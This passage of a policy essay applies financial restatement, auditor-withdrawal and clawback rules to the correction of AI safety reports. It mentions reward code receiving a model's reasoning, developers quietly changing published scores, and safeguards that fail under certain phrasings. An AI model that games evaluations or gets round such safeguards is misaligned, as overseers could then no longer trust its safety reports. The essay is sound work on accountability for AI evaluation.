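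AS 2905 covers facts about the company that come to light later. The auditor may also discover a deficiency in its own work, such as having skipped a necessary check. The version of PCAOB's *AS 2901* due to take effect on 15 December 2026 requires the auditor to respond to such a deficiency unless it is probable that nobody is relying on the report. If the company's most recent filing still includes the audit report, that is normally evidence that people are relying on it.

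### Kraft Heinz from warning to reissue

The food company Kraft Heinz restated several years of accounts in 2019. According to a later SEC order, employees in its purchasing division had negotiated misleading documents for about 59 transactions, which made the company's costs look about $50 million lower than they were. Kraft Heinz eventually corrected $208 million of cost savings from 295 transactions.

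| Date in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 March | Nasdaq notifies Kraft Heinz that it has broken the exchange's rules by not filing its 2018 annual report |
| 6 May | Kraft Heinz files its non-reliance notice and warns that its next quarterly report will also be late |
| 17 May | Nasdaq sends a second notice and gives the company until 11 September to catch up |
| 7 June | Kraft Heinz files the 2018 annual report, with restated accounts for 2016 and 2017 |

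The company issued the corrected accounts 32 days after the warning. Investors could already see in March that something was wrong, because the annual report was missing, but the company did not tell them to stop relying on the older accounts until May.

Kraft Heinz had nearly finished its investigation when it published the warning, so it could include preliminary figures. Its press release *Announces Election of Joao M. Castro-Neves to the Board of Directors* (2019), which also covered the restatement, reported that the final adjustments were in line with the preliminary ones. That match is reassuring, but it also suggests that Kraft Heinz could have warned investors earlier without figures, as ADM later did.

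Kraft Heinz risked delisting mainly because it was late in filing its reports. Stock exchanges require companies to file on time, and a restatement can delay several reports at once. A week after its own warning, ADM said it could not file its third-quarter report on time, as Bloomberg's *ADM Delays Financial Statement as It Reviews Previous Reports* (2024) described. The server maker Super Micro also risked losing its Nasdaq listing after missing the deadlines for an annual and a quarterly report. Fortune (2024) reported that the company hired a new auditor and gave the exchange a plan for catching up.

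### What the corrected accounts show

Kraft Heinz put its corrected figures in a new annual report, while ADM amended its old one. ADM added a note at the front giving the original filing date (12 March 2024), the years affected and the reason for the change. The original stays in EDGAR, the SEC's public database, so anyone can compare the two versions.

Companies label the corrected columns "as restated" and usually print the old and new figures side by side. Take the invented company from earlier that overstated an expense by $200 a year, so that it reported a profit of $800 instead of $1,000. It finds the error in year five and reissues its report for year four, which covers three years. Ignoring tax, the correction looks like this:

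| Profit | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As previously reported | $800 | $800 | $800 |
| Correction | +$200 | +$200 | +$200 |
| As restated | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Year one is not in the report, but its accounts were wrong too, so the company adds $200 to the profits it had accumulated by the start of year two. Other tables may also need correcting. EY's *Accounting changes and error corrections* (2023), a guide for accountants, advises a company that publishes five years of selected figures to adjust all five, including years outside the main accounts.

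The company explains the cause in a note, and the auditor refers to the revision in its new report. Management also has to reconsider whether it was right to call its internal controls effective, and the auditor may have to revisit its opinion on them. ADM had already found a material weakness in how it accounted for sales between divisions and had introduced new controls. While testing them in the third quarter of 2024, it found further errors that led to the restatement.

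### Stealth restatements

ADM had first tried a quieter correction, a little r restatement in its March 2024 annual report that revised three years of results for its divisions. Bloomberg Law's *Bigger Problems for ADM Lurk Within Small Accounting Error Fix* (2024) contrasted this with the company's larger troubles, including a suspended chief financial officer and a federal investigation. Nearly eight months after filing the annual report, and after discussions with SEC staff, ADM had to warn investors about it.

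Critics call a correction made without an Item 4.02 notice a "stealth restatement". The term is unfair to a company that has properly judged its error immaterial to the earlier accounts.

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Chung and Cohen (2019) studied how often companies avoided the Item 4.02 notice and whether this protected them from lawsuits. They started with 10,406 restatements from August 2004 to December 2013, and had 3,431 left after removing those that first appeared on other forms and those from companies missing from their financial databases. Companies used Item 4.02 for 470 of 620 restatements in 2005 (75.8%), but for only 80 of 330 in 2013 (24.2%).

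The errors may have become less serious, so the fall does not prove that companies were hiding serious ones. Companies were also more likely to file a notice when the error was large relative to their income, or when the restatement involved fraud or an SEC investigation, which roughly matches the rule's purpose.

Before any adjustment, investors brought class actions over 15.9% of the restatements with a notice and 15.0% of those without one. But companies might restate without a notice when they expect to be sued, which would hide any effect of the notice. Chung and Cohen therefore estimated how likely each company was to file a notice and took this into account when they compared lawsuits. They also adjusted for the fall in the share price and the seriousness of the restatement.

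After these adjustments, the odds of a lawsuit were about 24% higher with a notice. For a company with a 15% chance of a lawsuit, that would mean a chance of about 18%. The evidence for this estimate is weak. The p-value was 0.07 in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the direction Chung and Cohen predicted. An ordinary two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. The effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when they left out lawsuits that courts had dismissed.

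Chung and Cohen found a stronger result when they kept only one restatement per company and dropped those before 2007. The odds of a lawsuit were then about 62% higher with a notice, and the effect remained when they excluded dismissed cases. They concluded that companies that restate repeatedly had obscured the effect in the full sample. That's plausible, but the smaller sample also leaves out more than half the data. The study gives some reason to think that openness attracts lawsuits, although it can't show that any particular manager stayed quiet for that reason.

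Staying quiet also has legal risks. Chung and Cohen point out that investors could use a deliberate stealth restatement as evidence that the company intended to deceive them, and intent is one of the hardest things to prove in a fraud case. A prominent notice that barely moves the share price can help the company's defence, because it suggests that the error did not affect what investors paid.

### A non-reliance notice for a safety report

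An AI developer that quietly edits a system card has the same motive as a company that avoids Form 8-K. A standard notice would make this harder, and the form could be almost as short as ADM's. Take the earlier developer whose broken tool gave its model a hacking score of 12, below the threshold of 40. Its notice might read:

> On 10 July we found that a faulty tool had stopped our model from completing some hacking tasks. On 14 July we concluded that readers should no longer rely on the score of 12 in our January safety report, or on our conclusion that the model is below our threshold for cyberattacks. We do not yet know the correct score. Our biology tests used a different tool, so their results still stand. The report on our smaller model relied on the same score, so we are also withdrawing its conclusion about cyberattacks. Until we have rerun the test, we will apply the safeguards we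 require for models above the threshold. Our outside evaluator has read this notice and agrees with it. We expect to publish a corrected report by 11 August.

Unlike Item 4.02, this notice gives both the date of the discovery and the date of the conclusion, so readers can see how long the developer took to decide that it had a problem.

The developer would decide what to suspend by tracing the error from the score to the risk conclusion, then to the release decision, and then to reports on other models. To do this, it needs to know which conclusions depend on which results. A developer that has never recorded this may have to suspend more than it would like. Suspending a whole report would be simpler, but readers would lose sound results as well as bad ones.

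Some notices would suspend a conclusion but leave every score in place. When Anthropic learned that reward code had received Opus 4.6's reasoning, it could have told readers not to rely on that reasoning as evidence of the model's intentions until it had investigated. It could have left the coding scores in the same system card unchanged.

### Who should receive it

A company rarely knows all its shareholders, but an AI developer that sells access to a model has an account for each customer, so it can email the businesses that have built products on the model. It can also tell regulators and the outside evaluators it cited. If the fault is in a shared test, the people who maintain the test need to know too.

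The developer can't email everyone affected, because it may not know who has downloaded an open model or which journalists and researchers have copied a score. It also needs to post a public notice in a predictable place, at least at the top of the original report and on the page where people get the model. A shared public register would be better, because readers would not have to check every developer's blog. The SEC wanted companies' warnings on one form for the same reason.

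### Reconsidering the release

Investors can keep trading a company's shares after a non-reliance notice because they know the accounts are unreliable and can adjust the price they will pay. Someone at risk from a cyberattack can't adjust in the same way, so a developer that suspends a risk conclusion also has to decide what to do with the model.

The developer could sensibly start by asking which safeguards it left out because of the suspended conclusion. If it released a model without extra protection because the hacking score was 12, it could add that protection while it reruns the test. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5's biological risk. The developer could also use some of the milder measures O'Brien and colleagues described, such as lower limits on use, before it considers withdrawing the model.

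Withdrawing the model makes sense if the possible harm is severe and no available safeguard would reduce it enough. But withdrawal disrupts customers, who may depend on the model for harmless work, and a false alarm would make them less patient with the next warning. For an open model, withdrawal can only stop new downloads from the developer.

If every notice automatically took a model off the market, staff would be under heavy pressure never to conclude that a report is unreliable. Companies seem to avoid Item 4.02 disclosures even though the threat they face is much smaller. It would be better for one group to decide whether the report is reliable and another to decide what to do about the model, as long as the first group can publish its notice without waiting for the second.

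### The corrected report

A corrected safety report could follow the layout of restated accounts. For the hacking example, its main table might be:

| Item | As first published | As corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks completed | 12 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Position against the threshold of 40 | Below | Above |
| Extra safeguards required | No | Yes |
| Checkpoint tested | Released version | Same |

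The last row shows that the developer compared results from the same model before and after fixing the tool, so the increase came from the fix. The developer would then explain what caused the fault, name the other tests that used the tool, and describe how it had checked them. It should also explain why its review before publication missed the fault.

The old version should stay online, as FrontierMath's did, at a permanent address with a clear label and a link to the new one. People who cited the 12 can then check what they relied on, and outsiders can see what the developer changed.

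There is a modest precedent for requiring a company to keep a notice on its own website. The SEC rule that created Item 4.02 also lets companies announce changes to their ethics codes on their websites instead of on Form 8-K. A company that does so must leave the announcement up for at least 12 months and keep a copy for at least five more years. Notices about safety reports probably need to stay up longer, since people can use an open model indefinitely.

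### When the developer can't repeat the test

Rerunning an evaluation requires the old checkpoint, test and surrounding software, some of which may be gone. If the developer has kept the transcripts, it can still correct a grading mistake, as Anthropic did with some BrowseComp answers. Transcripts are much less useful if a fault, such as a broken tool, changed what the model did, since nobody knows how the model would have behaved otherwise.

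The developer may still be able to work out a range for the score. Suppose the broken tool affected 20 of the 100 hacking tasks, and the model failed all 20. Even if it could have completed them all, its score would be at most 32, so the conclusion that it was below 40 still holds. If the tool affected 40 tasks and the model failed them all, the score could be anything from 12 to 52. The developer then can't support the old conclusion and should withdraw it instead of guessing.

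A developer could also reasonably test the nearest surviving checkpoint, if it labels the result as a substitute and explains how the two versions differ. Similarly, when a company changes its accounting method but can't recalculate the effect on every past year, accounting rules have it go back as far as is practicable. A developer could likewise correct the reports it can check and list those it can't.

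All of this is easier if the developer keeps the released checkpoint, the test and the transcripts for as long as people use the model. The developer can't always keep a test that belongs to someone else, but it can record the exact version it used.

### Corrections that describe a hazard

A full correction may help an attacker. Suppose a developer reported that its safeguards block requests for help with dangerous viruses, then discovered that they fail when someone phrases the request a certain way. If it published the phrasing, more people could get past the safeguards.

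Under the PCAOB's rule for auditors who act alone, an auditor should be precise but disclose no more than it reasonably needs to explain how its report would have changed. The developer could likewise announce that its conclusion about biological safeguards is unreliable and leave out the method. It could send the details to regulators and government testers, and publish them once it had fixed the fault.

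Even a short notice shows attackers where to look. If the developer can fix the problem within a day or two, delaying the notice until then seems justified. A longer delay is harder to defend, because customers are relying on a safeguard that doesn't work, and some attackers may have found the weakness already.

A developer might also describe an embarrassing mistake as too dangerous to discuss. To prevent this, an outside expert could read the full correction and publicly confirm that the developer withheld only hazardous information. In any case, the developer should state in the public version that a fuller one exists.

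### When an outside evaluator withdraws its findings

Developers often cite outside evaluators, much as companies print an auditor's opinion next to their accounts. But an evaluator may learn after the report is out that the developer gave it the wrong checkpoint or left out an important fact. Under a rule like AS 2905, the evaluator would ask the developer for an explanation and decide whether the new information would have changed its findings. If so, and if people still relied on those findings, it would ask the developer to correct the report. If the developer refused, the evaluator would tell the developer's board, the regulator and the public that its findings no longer applied.

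Evaluators also make mistakes, as METR did with its time horizons. The developer is not at fault in such cases, and the evaluator's duty should resemble the one in AS 2901. The evaluator would correct its page and notify every developer that had cited the result, so that they could amend their reports. It would need a list of those developers, which is easy to keep for private evaluations but much harder for public scores that anyone can copy.

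Evaluators are in a weaker position than auditors. A developer may decide what an evaluator can see and publish, and an evaluator that withdraws a finding may lose access to the next model. AS 2905 advises even auditors to consult a lawyer, partly because of client confidentiality laws. An evaluator could protect itself by insisting on a contract, before it starts work, that lets it publicly withdraw its findings without the developer's permission. To match the auditor's duty, that right would have to continue after the contract ended.

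The contract could also include a letter requirement modeled on Item 4.02. Whenever a developer published a notice about a result that an evaluator had produced or checked, the developer would ask the evaluator to state in a letter whether it agreed with the notice, and would publish the letter within two business days of receiving it.

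## Recovering executives' pay after a restatement

After a company corrects its accounts, it has to check whether the old figures led it to overpay its executives. In the US, Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act penalises the top two officers after misconduct, while the SEC's Rule 10D-1 requires companies to recover overpayments whether or not anyone was at fault. Neither provision fits AI developers well, because their executives' pay is seldom based on safety results.

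### Section 304

Section 304, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Forfeiture of certain bonuses and profits*, applies when a company has to restate because of misconduct. The company's chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonus, incentive pay or share awards they received in the 12 months after it first published the false accounts, plus any profit from selling company shares in those months. They owe the full amounts, including pay they would have earned on correct figures. The SEC can exempt anyone it chooses.

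Congress did not specify whose misconduct counts. In *SEC v. Baker* (2012), a federal court in Texas agreed with the SEC that the two officers must repay even if they did nothing wrong. A commentary on vLex, a legal research service, described this as part of the SEC's aggressive use of the law against innocent executives. Four years later, in *SEC v. Jensen*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also held that misconduct by the company is enough, according to Simpson Thacher's *Rule 13a-14 Provides the SEC with a Cause of Action Against Executives* (2016). But the court did not define misconduct, as the title of Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Whose “Misconduct” Triggers SOX 304 Disgorgement* suggests.

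Section 304 depends on the SEC's willingness to enforce it, because shareholders can't sue under it themselves. A shareholder of Digimarc, a technology company, tried to sue its officers on the company's behalf, but the Ninth Circuit (2008) held that private parties have no right to bring such a case. Accounting Today's *SEC and PCAOB enforcement falls sharply* reports that the SEC started 10 accounting and auditing cases of all kinds in 2025, down from 31 in 2024.

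### Rule 10D-1

Rule 10D-1 relies on companies to recover the money themselves. A stock exchange must refuse to list a company that doesn't adopt and follow a recovery policy. The SEC said the rule's purpose was to return money that belonged to the company and its shareholders, "not to punish wrongdoing."

| | Section 304 | Rule 10D-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Restatement resulting from misconduct | Any Big R or little r restatement |
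| Who repays | Chief executive and chief financial officer | All current and former executive officers who served in the relevant period |
| Period | 12 months after the false accounts came out | Three completed financial years before the company had to restate |
| Amount | All bonuses, incentive pay and share awards, plus profits from selling shares | Only the excess over what the corrected figures would have earned |
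| Who acts | The SEC | The company, which risks losing its listing |

The three-year period runs back from the date when the company concluded, or reasonably should have concluded, that it had to restate. A company therefore can't protect its executives by delaying the decision or filing the corrected accounts late, although the deadline for a non-reliance notice is easier to postpone.

A company may give up a recovery only if its independent directors find that one of three exceptions applies:

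- **Cost:** paying outsiders to enforce the policy would cost more than the company would recover. The company must first make a reasonable attempt to get the money.
- **Foreign law:** recovery would break a law that the company's home country adopted before the SEC published the rule in November 2022. A lawyer from that country must confirm this.
- **Pensions:** recovery would probably cost a broad employee retirement plan its tax status.

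The company can't compensate an executive for the pay it recovers. It also can't favour some executives over others when it recovers money from a shared bonus pool.

Two checkboxes on the front of a company's annual report show whether it has gone through this process. The company ticks the first if the accounts correct an earlier error, and the second if the correction was a restatement that required an analysis of executives' pay. Cooley's *Form 10-K*, a law firm's guide, explains that a company must tick the second box after any required restatement, even if it quickly finds that nobody owes anything. A company that recovers nothing must briefly explain why.

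### A worked recovery

Suppose a chief executive's contract pays a bonus of 1% of annual profit. In June 2028 the company concludes it must restate its accounts, so the rule covers 2025, 2026 and 2027.

| Year | Reported profit | Restated profit | Bonus paid | Bonus on restated profit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $100 million | $90 million | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| 2026 | $110 million | $104 million | $1,100,000 | $1,040,000 | $60,000 |
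| 2027 | $120 million | $118 million | $1,200,000 | $1,180,000 | $20,000 |

The chief executive owes $180,000. If she paid 40% tax on it, she kept only $108,000, but she must still return the full $180,000 and try to get the tax back from the government. The SEC thought the executive should bear any remaining loss, since otherwise shareholders would. If the 2024 accounts were wrong too, she keeps the excess for that year, because it is outside the three-year period.

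The amount owed can depend more on the terms of the bonus than on the size of the error. If her bonus had instead been a flat $1 million for any year when profit reached $100 million, she would owe the full $1 million for 2025 and nothing for the other two years.

Section 304 could cost her far more. Suppose misconduct caused the error in the 2025 accounts, and in the year after the accounts were published she received her $1 million bonus and made $3 million by selling company shares. She would owe $4 million for those accounts alone, although the false profit had added only $100,000 to her bonus. The company could count anything she had already repaid under Section 304 towards what she owed under Rule 10D-1.

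In practice, recoveries are often less exact. The board may have used its discretion when it set the original bonus. In one of the SEC's examples, an executive's bonus is $3,000 under the formula, but the board pays only $2,000. With the corrected figures, the formula gives $1,800, so the executive owes $200. Bonuses based on the share price are harder to correct, because the company must estimate what the price would have been without the error. The SEC accepts a reasonable estimate, but the company must document it and give the documents to the stock exchange.

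### How often companies have recovered pay

Companies have rarely recovered anything. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) gives the results of a search of annual reports by the research service Deep Quarry:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that ticked the box for a corrected error | 289 | 235 |
| Companies that ticked the box for a pay analysis | 53 | 90 |
| Recoveries | 2 | 8 |

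Four more companies said in 2025 that they had not finished their analysis. Even if all four recovered money, only about 5% of the companies that reported an error that year would have done so.

This is partly because the rule covers only pay that executives received after the exchanges' own rules took effect in late 2023. A company that restated in 2024 could therefore usually recover only one year of annual bonuses, and one that restated in 2025 could recover two. Recoveries should become somewhat more common now that the full three years count.

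Many errors also don't affect bonuses. According to Ideagen's *Financial restatements report*, 27% of restatements in 2025 involved debt or equity, and the error was often in how an item was classified. Such an error may leave revenue unchanged, in which case an executive whose bonus depends on sales would owe nothing.

The checkboxes also suggest that some companies are not following the rule properly. The SEC's staff have indicated that a company should rarely tick the first box without the second, but 145 of the 235 companies did so in 2025. Cooley PubCo (2024) described an earlier count, for part of 2024, which found that companies with similar errors treated them differently. Some analysed their executives' pay and concluded that nobody owed anything, while others skipped the analysis. Gibson Dunn's *Did You Check The Right Box* describes six answers that the SEC's staff published in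 April 2025 to questions about the boxes and the related disclosures.

### Side effects

A clawback gives executives a reason to prevent errors, but also a reason not to admit them, because those who help decide whether an error is material may lose money if they decide it is. The SEC made this loss harder to avoid by covering little r restatements as well as Big R ones. Its economists thought little r restatements might be about three times as common, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rules On Compensation Clawbacks*. But an out-of-period adjustment still doesn't trigger a recovery, so an executive who wants to protect a bonus can argue that the error was too small to require any restatement.

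Boards can also shift pay towards forms the rule doesn't cover, such as salaries and shares that an executive receives simply for staying in the job. Pay Governance, a consultancy, warned the SEC that this exemption could lead companies to grant more such shares and tie less pay to performance. The SEC made the rule cover bonuses based on share prices partly to stop companies from switching to them. A move towards fixed pay would give executives less to gain from inflating profits, but it would also leave shareholders less to recover when the accounts were wrong.

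The small number of recoveries doesn't show whether the rule improves accounts, because there would be no recoveries whether the rule deterred every misstatement or everyone ignored it.

### The SEC's proposal to remove the checkboxes

The SEC adopted Rule 10D-1 by three votes to two, and the dissenting commissioners considered it too broad and too prescriptive. Latham & Watkins' *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful* (2025) argues that Congress authorised a much narrower rule. Paul Atkins, who became SEC chairman in April 2025, has mainly criticised the disclosure requirements, calling the rules on reporting executives' pay "a Frankenstein monster" (quoted in Thomson Reuters' *SEC Nears Proposal to Scale Back Executive Compensation Disclosures*).

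On 13 November 2026, the SEC proposed removing both checkboxes and some of the related disclosures. Companies would still have to recover excess pay (Akin, *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure*, 2026), but they would no longer have to put information about recoveries in a computer-readable format (Greenberg Traurig, *Securities And Exchange Commission Proposes Executive Compensation Disclosure Overhaul*, 2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

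The checkboxes are a small burden, and they let outsiders see that so many companies had apparently skipped the analysis. Without them, a researcher would have to search each company's accounts for corrections and then for any mention of executives' pay. Companies would have the same duty, but could more easily neglect it unnoticed.

### Officers' signatures

US law also requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify its annual and quarterly reports. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. Unlike a clawback, which takes effect after an error comes to light, certification makes a named person consider the accounts before anyone relies on them.

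In *Jensen*, the Ninth Circuit held that the SEC can sue an officer who certifies a false report, as well as one who fails to sign. It left open whether the officer must have known the report was false. One judge, Carlos Bea, would have required knowledge or at least recklessness. The question matters to an honest officer who relied on bad information from someone else.

Congress introduced certification in the same Act as the PCAOB and the rules on internal controls, so it is hard to measure how much certification alone has improved accounts. It doesn't prevent every mistake. Ideagen counted 391 restatements in 2025, and officers had certified nearly all the accounts that those companies corrected. But there might have been more errors without certification, and it gives the SEC a specific person to question when a report turns out to be false.

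### Recovering a launch bonus

Rule 10D-1 would do little about AI safety reports even if every developer were listed on a stock exchange. It covers pay that depends on financial results or the share price, and it excludes bonuses for completing a project, bonuses entirely at the board's discretion, and pay received before the company listed. A bonus for releasing a model by a certain date would normally be excluded as a bonus for completing a project.

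A developer could still apply the rule's reasoning to such a bonus. The developer in the earlier example published a hacking score of 12 when the true score was 45, above its threshold of 40. Suppose it had promised an executive $500,000 for releasing the model by 30 June, and released it on 15 June. The correct score would have required extra safeguards that took ten weeks to build, delaying the release to late August. The executive would have missed the bonus, so she should return all of it, even if the error was not her fault.

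It is hard to prove what would have happened. The executive could say that with more staff the safeguards would have been ready in two weeks. The directors may believe her, since they wanted the model released too. The contract could avoid this argument by making the bonus conditional on the model meeting the developer's own framework on the day of release. If the corrected report showed that it didn't, she would have to repay the money, however quickly the company could have built the safeguards.

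That version is easier to apply, but it makes $500,000 depend on whether a score is above or below 40. People with launch bonuses should therefore not help decide whether the score was wrong. The developer could also avoid recovery entirely by paying discretionary bonuses after successful launches, as companies can under Rule 10D-1.

### Cancelling deferred shares

A company can cancel pay that an executive hasn't received more easily than it can recover money she has spent. Suppose a developer grants an executive $4 million in shares, with $1 million becoming hers at the end of each year. If someone discovers a serious error after 18 months, the company still controls $3 million. Deferring pay suits safety reports because an error may take a long time to emerge, especially if it concerns training rather than a test score.

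Intelligize's *Companies Going Above and Beyond Clawback Requirements* reports a survey by the pay consultancy FW Cook in which about two-thirds of companies could recover kinds of pay that the SEC's rule doesn't cover. Many could also recover pay for misconduct or a breach of company policy without a restatement. An AI developer could add the same power to its share awards and use it when an executive hides a bad test result or ignores a warning that a published claim is false.

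When a bonus is based on profit, the board can use the corrected accounts to calculate how much the executive should lose. But a wrong hacking score doesn't imply any particular number of shares, so the board would have to choose a penalty, preferably from a scale it had published in advance. The amount would have to depend on fault, which brings back the arguments about misconduct that Rule 10D-1 avoids. That seems worth accepting, because an executive who could lose $3 million over an honest mistake would have a strong reason to discourage her staff from rechecking old reports.

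Even a fault-based penalty would tempt a guilty executive to stay quiet until her next batch of shares vested. The developer could reduce this temptation by keeping the right to recover shares for a few years after they vest. The penalty would also do little to deter a founder who already owned billions of dollars of shares.

### A named officer's certification

A signed certification is the easiest of these tools to adopt, because it doesn't depend on how the developer pays anyone. The signing officer could certify that the report identifies the checkpoint tested and any important differences from the released model, that it includes every result the developer knows would weaken its risk conclusion, and that staff checked the claims about training.

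This could have helped with the error that exposed Claude models' reasoning to reward code. An officer who had to sign a statement about training would have had a reason to ask how anyone knew the reasoning was hidden from that code. The officer might not have thought of the sampling that Redwood Research suggested, but staff who wanted to do it would have had a better argument for spending the time.

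The main objection is that the officer can't personally verify thousands of test results. She would ask the head of each team to sign a similar statement for her, and after a few releases everyone might sign without reading much. The question *Jensen* left open would also cause trouble. If the law punished only officers who knew a report was false, some would avoid asking questions. If it punished every error, officers would fill the report with so many qualifications that nobody could use it.

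A sensible compromise would be to make the officer certify specific checks as well as the final conclusion. A regulator can find out whether someone compared the tested and released checkpoints much more easily than it can find out what an executive believed about a model. An officer who had made sure the checks took place would have a good defence if the conclusion later proved wrong.

### Penalties on the company

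Penalizing the company avoids the need to find a guilty executive. Several teams may contribute to a wrong safety report without any one person knowing enough to see the problem, and it would be unfair to penalize whoever signed it for all the teams' mistakes. A regulator can also fine a private developer, whereas the threat of delisting works only on listed companies.

The company's owners pay the fine, though, and the executive who hurried the release may keep her bonus. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is also just 26 minutes or so of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year, so such a company could easily choose to risk a fine rather than delay a release by ten weeks. The $500,000 launch bonus is half the maximum fine, but losing it would probably matter more to the person deciding whether to wait.

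## What a restatement costs a company

A company that restates its accounts often loses part of its market value within days, and the loss is much larger when investors suspect fraud rather than an honest mistake. Its top executives become more likely to leave, and its competitors' shares can fall too. An AI developer that corrected a safety report would probably lose much less, and some corrections could make its model easier to sell.

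### How researchers measure the loss

Researchers use an event study to estimate how announcing a restatement affects a company's share price. They compare the change in the price with the change they would have expected without the news, based on how the rest of the market moved. The difference is called the abnormal return.

| Day | Company's shares | Whole market | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
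| Monday | −7% | −1% | −6% |
| Tuesday | −2% | +1% | −3% |
| Both days | | | −9% |

The restatement appears to have cost shareholders about 9% of $2 billion, or $180 million. Researchers include the second day because companies often announce restatements after trading closes. Some also adjust for how strongly a company's shares usually follow the market. If this company's shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the market, their expected fall on Monday was 1.5%, so the abnormal return was −5.5%.

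*Determinants of market reactions to restatement announcements* (Palmrose, Richardson and Scholz, 2004) studied 403 restatements from 1995 to 1999 and found an average abnormal return of about −9% over two days. Prices fell further when the restatement involved fraud, affected more accounts or reduced reported income.

The average fall in share price later became much smaller. In *The Changing Nature and Consequences of Public Company Financial Restatements*, a study for the US Treasury, Scholz (2008) examined 6,633 restatements from 1997 to 2006 and found share prices for 3,310 of them. The average abnormal return was −9.5% up to 2000 and −1.3% afterwards. The median for the whole decade was −0.9%, so the typical company lost little, and a few collapses, such as WorldCom's 93% fall, pulled the average down.

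Fraud became rarer over the decade, but this only partly explains why share prices fell less after restatements. Among restatements with share price data, about 22% involved fraud up to 2000 and about 5% afterwards. If investors had reacted to fraud and to other errors as strongly as before, the average fall would still have been about 7%, but they reacted less to both. Scholz linked the change partly to a falling market and later to calmer trading. Investors may also have expected some announcements, such as those in 2005, when many companies corrected their accounting for leases.

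### What an event study can't separate

Investors can learn from a restatement that the old figures were wrong, that the company earns less than they thought, and that its managers may be careless or dishonest. An event study measures the combined effect of all three, plus anything else the company announced that day.

Scholz did not adjust for other news. Abnormal returns were positive after 40% of the restatements, probably in part because some companies released good news at the same time. Share prices also fluctuate for no obvious reason, and this can easily hide the typical effect, which is under 1%.

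Researchers have found that share prices fall significantly even when a company restates because it had understated its profits. If investors cared only about the corrected figures, the shares should rise. The fall suggests that investors also worry about the managers or the cost of putting things right.

Investors seem to forgive honest mistakes fairly easily. *The importance of distinguishing errors from irregularities in restatement research* (Hennes, Leone and Miller, 2008) separated restatements that corrected errors from those that corrected irregularities, meaning apparently deliberate misstatements. The average abnormal return was −2% for errors and −14% for irregularities. Shareholders brought fraud-related class actions after most of the irregularities but only one of the errors.

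This is encouraging for anyone who wants AI developers to admit honest mistakes, but it depends on whether readers can tell that a mistake was honest. That is harder when a developer changes a number without explanation, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate.

Investors' loss of trust can last much longer than two days. A study reported by CPA Practice Advisor (2014) found that after a company corrected irregularities, investors responded less strongly to its earnings announcements for 11 quarters, or nearly three years, presumably because they trusted the figures less.

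An AI developer could suffer the same kind of loss even without a share price. After a serious correction, governments and researchers might give less weight to its next safety report. That would be hard to measure, because nobody records how much readers believe these reports.

### Lost reputation and legal penalties

The most ambitious attempt to separate these effects is *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008), which covers cases much worse than an ordinary restatement. It examines all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for misrepresenting their finances from 1978 to 2002, 454 of them on charges that included fraud. For the 384 companies with enough data, the abnormal returns on days when news of the case came out, from the first disclosure to the final penalty, added up to an average loss of 38%.

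They then divided the dollar losses into three parts. In the paper's example, a company has assets of $100, and investors value it at 1.5 times its assets, or $150. Its managers overstate the assets by $10, so its market value rises to $165. When the overstatement is revealed, the market value should fall by $15 even if nobody thinks worse of the managers.

Karpoff and colleagues estimated this part for real companies by multiplying each company's largest write-off during the case by the typical ratio of market value to assets in its industry. They subtracted the result, all fines and all lawsuit settlements from the total loss, and called the remainder lost reputation. The last column applies their averages to the example.

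| Part of the loss | Share of the total | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the inflated price | 24.5% | $15 |
| Fines and settlements | 8.8% | $5 |
| Lost reputation | 66.6% | $41 |

The company's value would fall from $165 to about $104, and its lost reputation would cost it more than seven times as much as the legal penalties.

This remainder includes the cost of the investigation, new controls and more expensive borrowing, as well as reputation in the everyday sense. It may also include disappointment about the business. Suppose investors discover that the company is growing more slowly than they had believed, and will now pay only 1.2 times its assets. Its value would fall to $120 instead of $150, and the method would count the extra $30 as lost reputation.

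Karpoff and colleagues tried other ratios and reported that their main conclusion held. They also argued that their estimate was probably too low, because many write-offs were unrelated to the deception and they could not observe losses after a company's shares stopped trading. The general conclusion seems sound for serious misconduct, although the exact share is uncertain.

The restatements in this sample were unusually bad. When a restatement was the first sign of trouble, the company's shares fell by an average of 24% in one day, compared with about 9% over two days in the broader study by Palmrose and colleagues. An honest restatement therefore wouldn't necessarily cost a company 38% of its value.

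Reputational losses tended to be larger at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, which are unwritten expectations that a court could not easily enforce. AI developers rely on these too. A business that builds a product on a developer's model expects the developer to keep the model working and to mention serious faults, whatever the contract says. This is one reason to think customers might punish a developer that hid an error.

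### Managers' jobs and competitors' shares

Executives often leave after a restatement. *A changing of the guard* (Arthaud-Day, Certo and colleagues, 2006) compared companies that had filed a material restatement with similar companies that had not. Chief executives and chief financial officers at the restating companies were more than twice as likely to leave. For most of these executives, losing the job is a more realistic threat than a clawback, since companies have rarely recovered pay.

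*CEO turnover around earnings restatements and fraud* found that chief executives were also more likely to leave after more serious restatements, based on companies that restated between 1996 and 1999. Companies that changed their chief executive were more likely to face SEC enforcement later, so their boards may have recognised the worst cases early.

These comparisons don't prove that the restatement caused every departure. More than half of the companies in Scholz's study had lost money in the year before they restated, and some of their executives might have left anyway. Companies also tend to describe a finance chief's departure as voluntary, which makes dismissals hard to count.

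Boards are less likely to dismiss a chief executive who founded the company. Founders run several of the leading AI developers, so the threat of dismissal may be weaker there. A board could still dismiss the head of a safety team, but that would be unfair if the founder had rushed the report.

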